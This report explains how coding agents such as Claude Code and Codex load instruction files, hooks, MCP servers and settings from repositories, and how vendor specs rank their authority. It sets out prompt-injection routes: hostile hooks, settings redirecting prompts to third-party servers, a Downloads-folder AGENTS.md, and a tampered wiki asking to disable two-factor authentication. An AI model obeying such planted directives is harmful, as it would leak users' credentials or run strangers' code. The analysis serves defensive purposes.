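# Trusting instructions and executable configuration that arrive inside a repository

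## Coding agents and the files a repository brings with it

A coding agent is a language model and a surrounding program that together read and edit code and run commands for a user. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent works inside a repository, a project's folder of files with its recorded history. Besides source code, the program loads notes on how to behave in that project and settings, some of which start other programs. Often the user wrote none of these files. Whoever wrote them gains some influence over commands that run with the user's own access to files, networks and passwords, so how much an agent trusts the files is a security question.

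Such files are common. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 15 to 20% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent. Their searches on 20 October 2025, now more than a year ago, returned about 110,000 matches for CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, and about 37,500 for AGENTS.md, which several agents use.

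### How a repository changes hands

Most repositories use Git, a program that keeps the past versions of a project. A developer records a change by making a commit, which stores the altered files with a short message and the author's name. A clone is a copy of the repository and its history on another machine. Someone without permission to change a project directly can publish their commits separately and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge them.

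Git doesn't distinguish source code from an agent's settings, so cloning a repository downloads both. This is intentional, and Anthropic advises teams to commit their Claude Code project files so that everyone works with the same conventions and tools.

### The agent's loop

Robbes and colleagues describe how an agent works as a loop. The program sends the model the task, then checks the reply for requests to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a shell command. If it finds one, it may first ask the user's permission. It then carries out the request, adds the result to the exchange and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. Claude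 Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The model only produces text, and the program runs the commands. The program runs them as the user, so the agent can in principle do anything the user could do from the command line. Permissions are one of two kinds of limit on this. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves file edits and most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

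The other limit is a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and credentials a process can reach. Unlike a permission prompt, a sandbox still restricts a command after the user approves it. Without a sandbox, a shell command that the user approves in manual mode can write anywhere the user's account can. But according to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

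Every result goes back into the exchange, so any text the agent reads can affect its next action. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is planting text intended to make a model act against its user's wishes. The text can be in a README (the file that introduces a project to human readers), a code comment or an error message. Instruction files are a harder case because the model is supposed to follow them.

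### Text the model reads and settings the program executes

A repository can influence an agent through the model, the agent's program, or scripts that somebody runs. These routes differ in whether anything evaluates the content before it takes effect.

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md work through the model. They are plain text, typically a page or two of build commands, naming conventions and notes on where things are. The program puts this text into the model's context, the material available to it when it produces a reply, and the model tries to follow it. In Claude Code, the contents of CLAUDE.md arrive as a user message, and Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. The model may decline a harmful instruction, but it may also ignore a sensible one, so a team that writes "never touch the production database"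 only in CLAUDE.md has weak protection.

The agent's program applies project configuration without evaluating whether the settings are suspicious. Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory* states that permissions and hooks in `.claude/settings.json` apply "whether Claude follows them or not". The program parses the file and does what it specifies unless a built-in check stops it, such as a prompt asking whether the user trusts the folder.

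Hooks and MCP servers deserve particular attention in a repository's configuration because they start processes. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in an agent's session. Anthropic provides such points at the start and end of a session, when the user submits a prompt, and before and after each tool call. Teams use hooks, for instance, to format a file after each edit or to block dangerous deletions. For rules that must hold, Anthropic recommends a hook over a line in CLAUDE.md. Hooks make good safeguards because they run automatically, but this also makes them risky when a stranger has written them.

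An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent's program contacts a remote server over the network. A local server, as Anthropic explains, runs as a process on the user's own machine.

Build scripts, the command files that install, compile or test a project, take effect only when a developer or the agent runs them. The agent may run a script during its task without reading it first.

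Codex has the same division. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to controlling Codex, classes the configuration file config.toml as a hard runtime control and AGENTS.md as natural-language instructions, and it advises using configuration for boundaries that need enforcing. It also reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. A setting therefore restricts an agent only to the extent that the program enforces it.

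A single file can contain both text for the model and commands that run automatically. A skill, for example, is a reusable prompt, but it can include a line that Claude Code runs as a shell command, inserting the output into the prompt before the model sees it. Conversely, a hook can pass a question to a model instead of running a command, so that the model exercises some judgement. Settings also change what instructions can achieve. If CLAUDE.md recommends running the tests and settings.json allows the test command to run without asking the user, the repository has supplied both the suggestion and the permission.

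### The main file types

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) groups the files that matter to an agent's security by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. The last group is editor and browser extensions, which users mostly install separately. The table covers the other three groups, with examples mainly from Claude Code and from the Codex files described in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

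| File type | Example | What reads it | When it takes effect | Can it start a process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` | The model | At session start; in subfolders, when the agent works on a file there | Only if the model decides to run a command |
| Rule for part of a project | `.claude/rules/testing.md` | The model | When the agent opens a matching file | Only if the model decides to run a command |
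| Skill | `.claude/skills/security-review/SKILL.md` | The program, then the model | When the user types its name or the model selects it | Yes, through command lines in its text |
| Subagent definition (a helper with its own instructions) | `.claude/agents/code-reviewer.md` | The program and the helper's model | When the user or the main agent hands it a task | Through the tools it allows |
| Project settings | `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | The program | From session start; Codex requires a trusted project | Yes, through hooks |
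| Hook | An entry in `.claude/settings.json`, or `.codex/hooks.json` | The program | At its set point, such as after an edit | Yes |
| MCP server entry | `.mcp.json` | The program | At session start, after approval | Yes, if the server is local |
| Editor task | `tasks.json` | The code editor | When the user opens the folder or starts the task | Yes |
| Build script | `package.json`, `Makefile` | The package manager or build tool | When a person or the agent runs it | Yes |
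| Ordinary text | `README.md`, code comments | The model | When the agent opens the file | Only if the model decides to run a command |

The last column does not cover every danger. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found settings files that started nothing but changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so that prompts and source code went to a third party's server. OpenAI's Codex blocks this in project files by ignoring any setting that would redirect credentials, change the model provider or run notification commands, and it prints a warning.

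### Who can put a file there

A repository's owner and anyone else who can commit to it can add any of these files. A user who examined the project last month may receive a changed settings file with today's update. When a project's CLAUDE.md pulls in text from outside the working folder, Anthropic's Claude Code lists the files for the user before loading them, to protect against what others commit to a shared project.

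Anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project. The submitted files stay out of the main version until a maintainer merges them, but a reviewer who fetches the proposed version to try it has them on disk, and so does an automated system that tests or reviews the request.

Dependencies are other people's packages, which a package manager downloads into the project or onto the machine. The project has no authority over their maintainers, and an update can replace a package's scripts without any change to the project's own code.

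A folder can also arrive outside Git, as an archive from a client or an exercise for a job applicant. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a malicious editor task in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. An archive can also contain files that a clone would normally lack, such as a .claude/settings.local.json that somebody else prepared. Claude Code keeps a user's personal settings for a project in that file and has Git ignore it. If the user has never trusted the folder, Claude Code now waits for the trust prompt before it applies any MCP server approvals from the file.

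Agents also write to repositories. Claude Code can generate a first CLAUDE.md by analyzing the code, and its subagents can keep notes in a folder that teams commit and share. So text written by one person's agent can become context for a colleague's agent.

### From clone to first prompt

A small web application might have a repository of harmless files that includes its source code, a README.md and a package.json. For Claude Code, it also has a CLAUDE.md with build commands and conventions, a .mcp.json that defines a local server for the team's issue tracker, a rule file for tests at .claude/rules/testing.md and a skill for security reviews. Its .claude/settings.json lets Claude Code run the test command without asking and sets a hook that runs a formatter after each edit.

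When a developer clones the repository, Git writes the files to disk, but the agent hasn't read any of them yet. The first time the developer starts Claude Code in the folder, it displays a trust prompt asking whether they trust the folder. If they say yes, a second prompt asks whether to approve the server defined in .mcp.json. Once they approve it, Claude Code starts the server as a process.

The program reads settings from managed-settings.json if the developer's employer has installed one, from the developer's own ~/.claude/settings.json and ~/.claude.json, and from the project's .claude/settings.json. It would also read .claude/settings.local.json, but a fresh clone has none. The formatter hook and the permission for the test command are now active. If the project had defined a session-start hook, its command would already have run.

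Next the program fills the model's context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for each part in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text:

- the built-in system prompt, 4,200
- MEMORY.md, the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, 680 (missing on a first visit)
- details of the machine and folder, 280, with the Git branch and recent commits in a separate block
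- the names of the issue tracker's tools, 120
- one-line descriptions of available skills, here including the one in .claude/skills/security-review/SKILL.md, 450
- the developer's personal ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, 320
- the project's CLAUDE.md, 1,800

These add up to 7,850 tokens. In the same illustration, the user's first request, to fix a bug in the login code, takes 45. The project's instruction file alone is forty times as long as the request, and the terminal has displayed none of it. The agent has not yet opened README.md, package.json or the source code.

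Once the developer sends that request, the agent reads the login code and then its test file, and opening the test file loads .claude/rules/testing.md into the context. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, which causes the package manager to execute the test command in package.json. The model chooses to run the tests, but the formatter runs automatically after each edit, without appearing in the terminal.

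## How instruction files reach the model

The session described above loaded one instruction file from the project. Larger projects often have several, in different folders and for different agents. The agent's program selects which to load and in what order, and the model has to reconcile their contents.

The table shows which file names each agent looks for. The Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, and the Claude Code row comes from Anthropic's documentation. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule locations for Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent. The last row comes from GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) and covers the version of Copilot that works on tasks in the background.

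| Agent | Instruction files it looks for in a project |
|---|---|
| Codex | `AGENTS.override.md`, `AGENTS.md`, then any other names the user has listed |
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, `CLAUDE.local.md`, `.claude/rules/`; by default, `AGENTS.md` only if the first three are missing |
| Cursor | `.cursor/rules/`, the older `.cursorrules`, `AGENTS.md` |
| Copilot coding agent | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `.github/instructions/`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` |

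A file written for one agent can steer another. Agents can also copy text from each other's instruction files. When Claude Code drafts a CLAUDE.md with its `/init` command, it includes relevant parts of any Cursor and Copilot rules it finds.

### Codex

Codex assembles its instructions once, at the start of a session. It looks first in the user's `~/.codex` folder, then works down from the project root, usually the top folder of the Git repository, to the folder where the user started it. It takes at most one file from each folder, so an AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md beside it. Codex joins the files in this order and stops adding them when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, a limit the user can raise. Files closest to the starting folder are added last, so they are the most likely to be left out.

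When files conflict, OpenAI's rule is that the later one takes precedence, but Codex doesn't delete the earlier text. In OpenAI's example, the instruction in the user's personal file is to run `npm test` after changing JavaScript, while the one in the `services/payments` file is to use `make test-payments` instead. In a session started in that folder, the model receives both instructions and has to work out which applies.

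The same order places a repository's file after the user's standing instructions. OpenAI's sample personal file also includes an instruction to ask before adding production dependencies. If a project's file allowed Codex to add them without asking, the project's file would prevail under OpenAI's rule because it comes later.

Each message to the model has a role, which indicates how much weight the message should have. Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Codex sends its sandbox rules as a developer message and the combined AGENTS.md text as a user message. The user's typed request comes next, also as a user message, so role alone doesn't rank the file below the request.

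Codex has instead ranked them in the text of its built-in prompt. An earlier change to that prompt, *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, added an instruction to put the user's direct instructions above AGENTS.md. It also described the file's text as part of the developer message, which no longer matches Bolin's account from January 2026. A guide on Mintlify, a documentation platform, gives the same ranking, with the user's chat prompts always overriding the file. Users who want their own standing instructions to outrank the repository's by role can put them in the `developer_instructions` setting in config.toml, which Codex sends as a developer message.

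### Claude Code

Claude Code searches more widely, loading CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md from the folder where the user starts it and from every folder above that, so it can pick up files from outside the repository. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a file installed by the user's employer comes first, then the user's `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, then the project's files. Within each folder, CLAUDE.local.md follows CLAUDE.md. Users can exclude any of these files, except their employer's, by name or pattern.

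Anthropic doesn't promise that instructions in later files override earlier ones. If two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and if a user's personal rule conflicts with a project rule, Claude may follow either. All this text arrives in a user message after the system prompt. Users can add instructions to the system prompt only through an option at launch.

The model can receive different text from what a person sees in CLAUDE.md. A line with an @ sign and a path imports another file, which can import more, up to four levels deep, so a reviewer has to open those files too. Claude Code also removes HTML comments in their own block, though the model receives them if it later opens the file with its reading tool. The command `/context all` lists the instruction files loaded at launch.

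According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026 in projects with no CLAUDE.md. Five days later, Anthropic extended this support to sessions that reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, and to sessions with telemetry disabled. In repositories that had only an AGENTS.md, Claude Code now loaded instructions that previously had no effect on it.

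When Claude Code checks for a project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md, it looks in the working folder and the folders above it, and doesn't count the user's personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that an AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder therefore also takes effect in sessions started in its subfolders, even if the user has a personal CLAUDE.md. Interactive sessions do display the path of the AGENTS.md they have loaded. Users can change which files Claude Code reads, but a project's own settings can't.

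### Cursor and Copilot

According to Cai and colleagues, Cursor and similar editors retrieve the relevant rules when the user interacts with the assistant and insert them into the model's context. Loading has not always been reliable. In the Cursor forum thread *AGENTS.md is ignored*, Cursor support acknowledged an open issue with AGENTS.md files in subfolders. The user who complained also seemed to find that version 2.1.26 sometimes failed to apply even the file in the root folder.

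Copilot's coding agent accepts an AGENTS.md in the root folder and others in subfolders, each of which applies to its own part of the project. GitHub's announcement lists the accepted files but gives no order or rule for conflicts, so a team that keeps both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md can't tell from it which one takes priority.

### Subfolders and bundled libraries

Codex stops searching at the folder where it started. If a developer starts it in the root folder of OpenAI's example project and asks for a change to the payments code, it doesn't load the payments team's file. Aident's *Fix Codex Nested AGENTS.md Not Loading*, a vendor's troubleshooting post, describes the same behavior and recommends telling Codex which nested file to read. *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) likewise describes skills as the only Codex instructions that load conditionally. The older built-in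 prompt instructed the model to look for AGENTS.md files in subfolders itself, so loading them depended on the model following that instruction.

Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md the first time the model reads, writes or edits another file there, and the terminal displays a line with its path. Claude Code truncates very long files. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the model receives the first 40,000 characters and a note to read the rest. A subfolder's AGENTS.md can load in a similar way when the project relies on AGENTS.md and that subfolder has no CLAUDE.md.

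Many projects keep copies of other people's libraries in their own folders. A library may include a CLAUDE.md that its maintainers wrote for their contributors, with the library's test commands and conventions. Anthropic's description of the loading rule includes no exception for third-party code, so an agent that opens a library file to see how a function works would also receive the library's instructions. Anthropic offers the exclusion setting for a similar problem in large shared repositories, where one team's agent picks up another team's instruction files.

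Aident warns that an unexpected `.git` entry can make Codex treat a nested folder as the project root. A developer who starts Codex inside a bundled library with such an entry would get the library's AGENTS.md but not the surrounding project's.

### When the program summarizes a long session

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As a session nears that limit, the program compacts it by replacing the earlier conversation with something shorter, which in Claude Code is a summary. Claude Code then rereads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk and reinserts it in full. According to Anthropic, it summarizes nested CLAUDE.md files and path-specific rules along with the rest of the conversation, and reloads them only when the model next works on a matching file.

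After compaction, the repository's main instructions are reloaded word for word from disk, but instructions that the user only typed are not stored in a file. If a developer began by asking the agent to leave the billing code alone, whether that restriction survives depends on how well the summary preserves it. Anthropic advises adding such instructions to CLAUDE.md if they need to persist. Rereading the file also means that a session can continue under a version that did not exist when the session began, for example after the developer downloads a colleague's changes.

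Codex also compacts conversations automatically. Bolin explains that it replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's understanding of the original conversation. The user can't read that item to check which instructions were kept.

Compliance may decline even before compaction. Cai and colleagues cite experiments by McMillan and colleagues in which agents became less likely to follow their rules as they generated more code within a session. The length and structure of the rule file made a negligible difference. Anthropic, by contrast, says longer files reduce adherence and recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, but it gives no supporting figures.

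### What the files contain and how often they change

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for Copilot. Each repository had at least five GitHub stars and contributions from coding agents. The search covered only root folders, so the figures leave out nested files. The median file length was 485 words for Claude Code, 335.5 for Codex and 535 for Copilot.

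Implementation details appeared in 69.9% of cases, architecture in 67.7%, and build and run commands in 62.3%, but security appeared in only 14.5%. Because commands are so common, anyone screening these files can't tell a hostile file from a useful one just by whether it tells the agent to run something.

The files also change often. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues counted 5,655 commits to the Claude Code files, 2,767 to the Codex files and 2,237 to the Copilot files. That is roughly six, four and three commits per file, including the one that created it. Developers tended to edit the files in short bursts, adding text more than deleting it.

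Cai and colleagues studied Cursor and four similar editors. They extracted 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects and analyzed 1,540 changes to rules. The most common reasons for changes in the project histories were adding context (29.17%) and enriching existing rules (26.59%). But 77.78% of the 99 developers they surveyed reported changing rules to correct the AI's errors.

For 160 of the changes, they also measured how far the project's files complied with the rule. Average compliance rose from 49.14% before the change to 72.13% after. Developers may have corrected some of the code themselves when they revised a rule, so the increase may not be entirely due to agents following it.

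### Whether the files improve an agent's work

Given the security risk, a cautious user might turn instruction files off. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a controlled comparison, helps estimate what that user would lose. It tested coding agents on the same kinds of task with and without instruction files, in two settings. The first used established tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in popular GitHub projects, with instruction files that language models wrote following the agent developers' recommendations. The second used a new collection of issues from repositories whose developers had committed their own instruction files.

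Across several agents and models, the files tended to lower the share of tasks completed, and they raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, and they tested more thoroughly and looked through more files. The researchers concluded that unnecessary requirements had made the tasks harder, and they recommend that the files include only minimal requirements.

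Cai and colleagues, who attribute the study to Gloaguen and colleagues, summarize its results more favorably, reporting no improvement from generated files and marginal gains from human-written ones. On either account, an agent that ignored the files would lose little performance on tasks like these and would cost less to run.

However, teams use the files for more than resolving issues. A patch can fix the bug and still ignore the project's naming conventions. A successful result also doesn't show whether the agent notified the security channel before rotating an API key, as OpenAI's sample payments file requires. Without the files, a team would have to repeat such requirements in each request or enforce them another way.

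## How much authority repository instructions have against the user's request

A team's rule about notifying its security channel only works if the agent follows it, but an agent that follows every line in an instruction file will also follow lines written by a stranger. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how their models should rank instructions from different sources, and the AGENTS.md format has a short rule on this. All three rank the user's explicit request above the repository's file. The harder cases are those where the file contains an instruction to do something the user never mentioned.

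### OpenAI's chain of command

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the one with the higher level applies, or the later one if their levels are the same. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. The table lists the levels in the 27 October 2025 version from highest to lowest, with examples from a coding session.

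| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Don't give instructions for making weapons |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Rules for one product or age group |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | The sandbox rules that Codex sends |
| User | The person using it | "Fix the bug in the login code" |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | How much explanation to give with code |
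| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments, the model's own messages | A README that the agent opens |

The ranking orders instructions by source rather than merit. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends this choice by arguing that training a model to obey only instructions OpenAI considered good for society would leave the company judging morality "at a very broad level". Ranking by source works well when the source is clear, but the source of instructions in a repository file often isn't.

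Under the 2025 text, the model should treat any instruction in tool output or quoted text as information. Such text gains authority only when someone entitled to instruct the model delegates it, and that person can delegate only part of it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells the model to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore any that would affect substance. The preferences include a thank-you line and a demand for shipping discounts. The model should add the thank-you and still refuse free shipping.

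OpenAI holds that a user who asks a coding assistant to implement a feature implicitly delegates some authority to AGENTS and README files and to relevant code comments. The model should ignore directives that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If a directive might be intended but could have serious side effects, it should ask the user. Otherwise it should proceed on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

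Even when a user explicitly tells a model to follow a document, that document's authority has limits. OpenAI describes a user who tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. Although the user named the page, the model should stop and ask whether the user intended these steps. More generally, when it is unclear where an instruction came from, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking before it takes any action that could do harm.

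Codex complicates this scheme by sending the combined AGENTS.md text as a user message. Ordinary text in a user message has the user's authority, whereas the same file opened with a reading tool has none until somebody delegates it. OpenAI's definition of the user role also includes "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so the model can't tell from the role whether a person typed the text. The typed request still takes priority because it comes after the file, and later messages replace earlier ones at the same level.

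Codex's loading order doesn't protect the user's standing instructions in the same way. The reasoning behind the chain of command would rank a personal AGENTS.md above a project's file, which has only delegated authority, but Codex loads the project's file after the personal one.

### The version of 29 October 2026

OpenAI has since reorganized the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). An updated chain of command is now in the part on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

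Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Some related changes matter for repositories. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk, whereas in 2025 OpenAI mentioned it as one cause of misaligned goals, alongside misunderstandings of the task. A new note bars the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so an agent shouldn't hand a forbidden step to a subagent defined in the repository.

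The principle of controlling and communicating side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already permit. The effect on repository instructions depends on how much of the user's authority they carry. If a project file counted as the user's own instructions, a line in it could turn off the agent's caution about side effects, which few users mean to allow when they ask for a bug fix.

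### Anthropic's constitution and the AGENTS.md rule

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It names three kinds of principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, because these sources are not principals. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't follow those instructions directly, but should consider their presence when deciding what its principals want.

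This is close to OpenAI's default, and Anthropic likewise leaves room for judgement about particular sources. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of an unreliable website. Anthropic also wants Claude to trust a channel less the more easily someone could tamper with it. The constitution is stricter about approvals passed along by another AI agent. If that agent had no authority to approve the action, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved it. The same reasoning would apply to a claim in a project file that the user has already approved deployments.

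A CLAUDE.md file is harder to classify than an email. Anthropic identifies users by their role in the conversation, and Claude Code delivers the file in a user message, so a stranger's text can appear to come from the user. It lacks the signs that mark a shared email as someone else's writing.

The AGENTS.md format's documentation, *AGENTS.md*, has a shorter rule for conflicts: the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence over other files, and the user's explicit chat prompts override every file. This works for disagreements between honest people, such as when a payments team uses a different test command from everyone else. But a file's location isn't evidence that whoever wrote it acted in good faith. In a project with a bundled library, the closest file may come from the library's maintainers, whom the user has never dealt with. Giving the user's prompts precedence also doesn't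 help when a file covers a subject the user hasn't mentioned, because the file then doesn't conflict with anything the user said.

### What opening a project delegates

A developer who starts an agent in a project usually wants it to follow the project's conventions when writing code. The sample file in the format's documentation lists installation, server and test commands, and style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. Requiring the developer to authorize each of these separately would defeat the purpose of the file.

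A developer working in a repository has seldom agreed to let the author of its instruction file use the developer's cloud password, email a customer or edit files elsewhere on the computer. No technical marker separates these requests from ordinary instructions, because the agent runs with the user's access and a request to use a credential looks like any other sentence in the file. Such a request may also be legitimate. OpenAI's sample payments file tells the agent to notify the security channel before an API key changes, which implies that an agent may sometimes handle keys.

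The 2025 Model Spec uses a "scope of autonomy" to define which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop for approval. OpenAI notes that a product's design can set this scope, as with a coding assistant that has understood limits on changing code. Only the original user or developer can widen it. On this view, a repository file can guide the agent within the scope, for instance by naming the right test command, but can't extend the scope to the user's email account.

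Users mostly leave the scope of a request unstated. Someone who asks an agent to "fix the login bug" hasn't said whether it may install a package, restart the local database or push the result to GitHub. Much of the value of project files comes from filling such gaps, which makes it hard to tell when they start to extend the agent's powers.

The user's knowledge of the file also matters. OpenAI wants the model to consider how much the user probably knows about the text and how much control they have over it. A maintainer who wrote CLAUDE.md has endorsed it, but someone who just cloned the project may not know that the file exists, or that a nested one will load when the agent opens a subfolder. That user delegates authority, at most, to the kinds of instructions they would expect in an ordinary project file.

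### A test of four questions

These ideas reduce to four questions to ask about any directive in a repository. Neither company publishes them as a single test, and the table separates what the companies say from this report's synthesis.

| Question | Basis in OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts | What is synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive serve the task? | OpenAI: ignore what is clearly unrelated, and weigh how well the rest fits the request | Counting the project's ordinary conventions as part of the task |
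| What would it cost if it were malicious? | OpenAI: ask when side effects could be serious. Anthropic: take special care before destructive acts | Estimating the cost as if the author were hostile, however unlikely that is |
| Who could have written it? | OpenAI: consider the text's source and the user's control over it. Anthropic: match trust to how secure the channel is | Counting everyone able to change the file, including library maintainers and earlier agents |
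| Would the user be surprised? | OpenAI: minimize bad surprises, and consider what the user knows of the text | Taking surprise as a sign that the delegation doesn't reach this far |

The following way of combining the answers is also this report's synthesis. The harm a directive could do should determine how much assurance the agent needs from the other answers. If the worst outcome is an ugly line of code that the user can delete, the agent can follow a directive of doubtful origin. If a hostile version could leak a password or change something outside the project, the agent needs confirmation from the user. A good fit with the task isn't enough in that case, because an attacker can easily make a directive sound relevant.

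The name AGENTS.md shows what a file is for but doesn't show who wrote it. OpenAI suggests that an AGENTS.md checked into the current directory is likely more trustworthy than a "stuff.txt" in a downloads folder. This is a reasonable first guess, but it combines two signals, the file's name and its location. In the case Cornelißen described, the file in the Downloads folder is itself called AGENTS.md. A stranger's freshly cloned project can also have an AGENTS.md checked into the current directory.

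### Four harmless directives

Suppose first that the web application with the login bug, described earlier, has a CLAUDE.md that requires single quotes and no semicolons. Following this rule helps the fix fit into the existing code. A malicious formatting rule could do little more than make the code look odd, and the user would see that when reviewing the change. The agent should therefore follow the rule whoever wrote it, but only in the lines it edits. Reformatting two hundred other files would make the fix hard to find and surprise a user who asked for one bug fix.

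The file also tells the agent to run `npm test` after each change. Nearly every user would expect this, and the AGENTS.md documentation tells project authors that agents will try to run the checks they list. The risk is harder to judge, because the directive only names a command and package.json determines what the command does. A hostile test script could do anything the user's account can do, so it matters who can change package.json, not just who can change CLAUDE.md. The agent can run the tests in a team's own project, but in a stranger's project it should read the script first, then either run it somewhere isolated or ask the user. OpenAI similarly advises developers to tell the model whether a terminal controls a personal computer or a disposable sandbox.

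Suppose the file tells the agent to download the current description of the login service from the team's documentation server before changing the code that calls it. The directive serves the task, and a plain download reveals little. If the project already uses that server, the agent can fetch the document and mention it afterwards. The document is still tool output, and it doesn't gain authority just because a trusted file pointed to it. If the file instead tells the agent to upload something, even an error log that looks harmless, the agent should first ask the user and show what it would send, since logs can contain passwords and customer data. OpenAI counts web requests that carry sensitive user data as side effects and wants the model to evaluate the destination as well as the tool.

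In the last case, the user asks for the login fix but wants the tests left alone because a colleague is rewriting them. CLAUDE.md requires a new test with every bug fix. That rule is sensible, easy to follow and probably written by the user's own team, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the AGENTS.md documentation all put the user's direct instruction first. The agent should leave the tests alone and mention in its answer that the project normally requires a new test with each fix, so that the user can tell the colleague.

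### Markers for unreviewed contributions

In all of these cases the project and the user want roughly the same thing. That isn't always true of the directives two Linux projects wrote in 2026. NetworkManager, which manages network connections, and systemd, which starts and supervises services, both used AGENTS.md to expose contributors who submit an agent's work without reading it.

systemd's file began as ordinary guidance. TechFeed's *systemd 260-rc3 Released With AI Agents Documentation Added* describes notes on architecture, coding style and testing, along with a requirement to disclose AI help. In version 260.1, systemd's *AGENTS.md* has a note restricting additions to points that someone has seen an agent get wrong. Some people took the file as an endorsement of AI-written code. AI Productivity's *systemd Rejects Call to Ban AI Code* reports that a request to ban such code was closed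 as "not planned".

*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes markers that two projects tell agents to leave in their submissions. In NetworkManager, the maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer added a line requiring agents to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any commit message, merge request description or review reply they write. The project's automated checks search submissions for the word. In systemd's 262-rc2 release, an agent that changes a source file must also add a notice at the top of the README. The notice tells the contributor to delete it to confirm that they have reviewed the change, so if a pull request still has the notice, probably nobody read it.

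The maintainers have a good case. Churchill points out that a contributor can produce a patch in two minutes that the project may then have to maintain for years. Neither project bans AI, and both are entitled to set terms for what they accept. They also have few other ways to instruct an outside contributor's agent. A draft from the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) describes AGENTS.md as the only place where a project can reliably tell an agent what it must not do.

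Following the instruction, however, doesn't help with the user's request and may count against the user. The word that NetworkManager's file requires goes into text published under the contributor's name, and it works only if the contributor doesn't notice it. It can also mislead the maintainers, because it shows that an agent drafted the message but not whether the contributor reviewed the code. A contributor may have checked every line of code and overlooked one odd word in the description, or recognized the word and left it in because the file requires it.

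Other projects have had much the same argument. In *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a discussion of whether to add such a file to the Bitcoin Core software, one concern was that disclosure tags could reveal AI use unintentionally. Project member maflcko replied that the project already expects contributors to understand their changes, so those who want to hide their AI use but don't read their own submission have only themselves to blame. In a policy debate at Drupal, a system for building websites, one participant warned that shaming people makes them hide their AI use or leave, but agreed that others shouldn't have to clean up unreviewed output.

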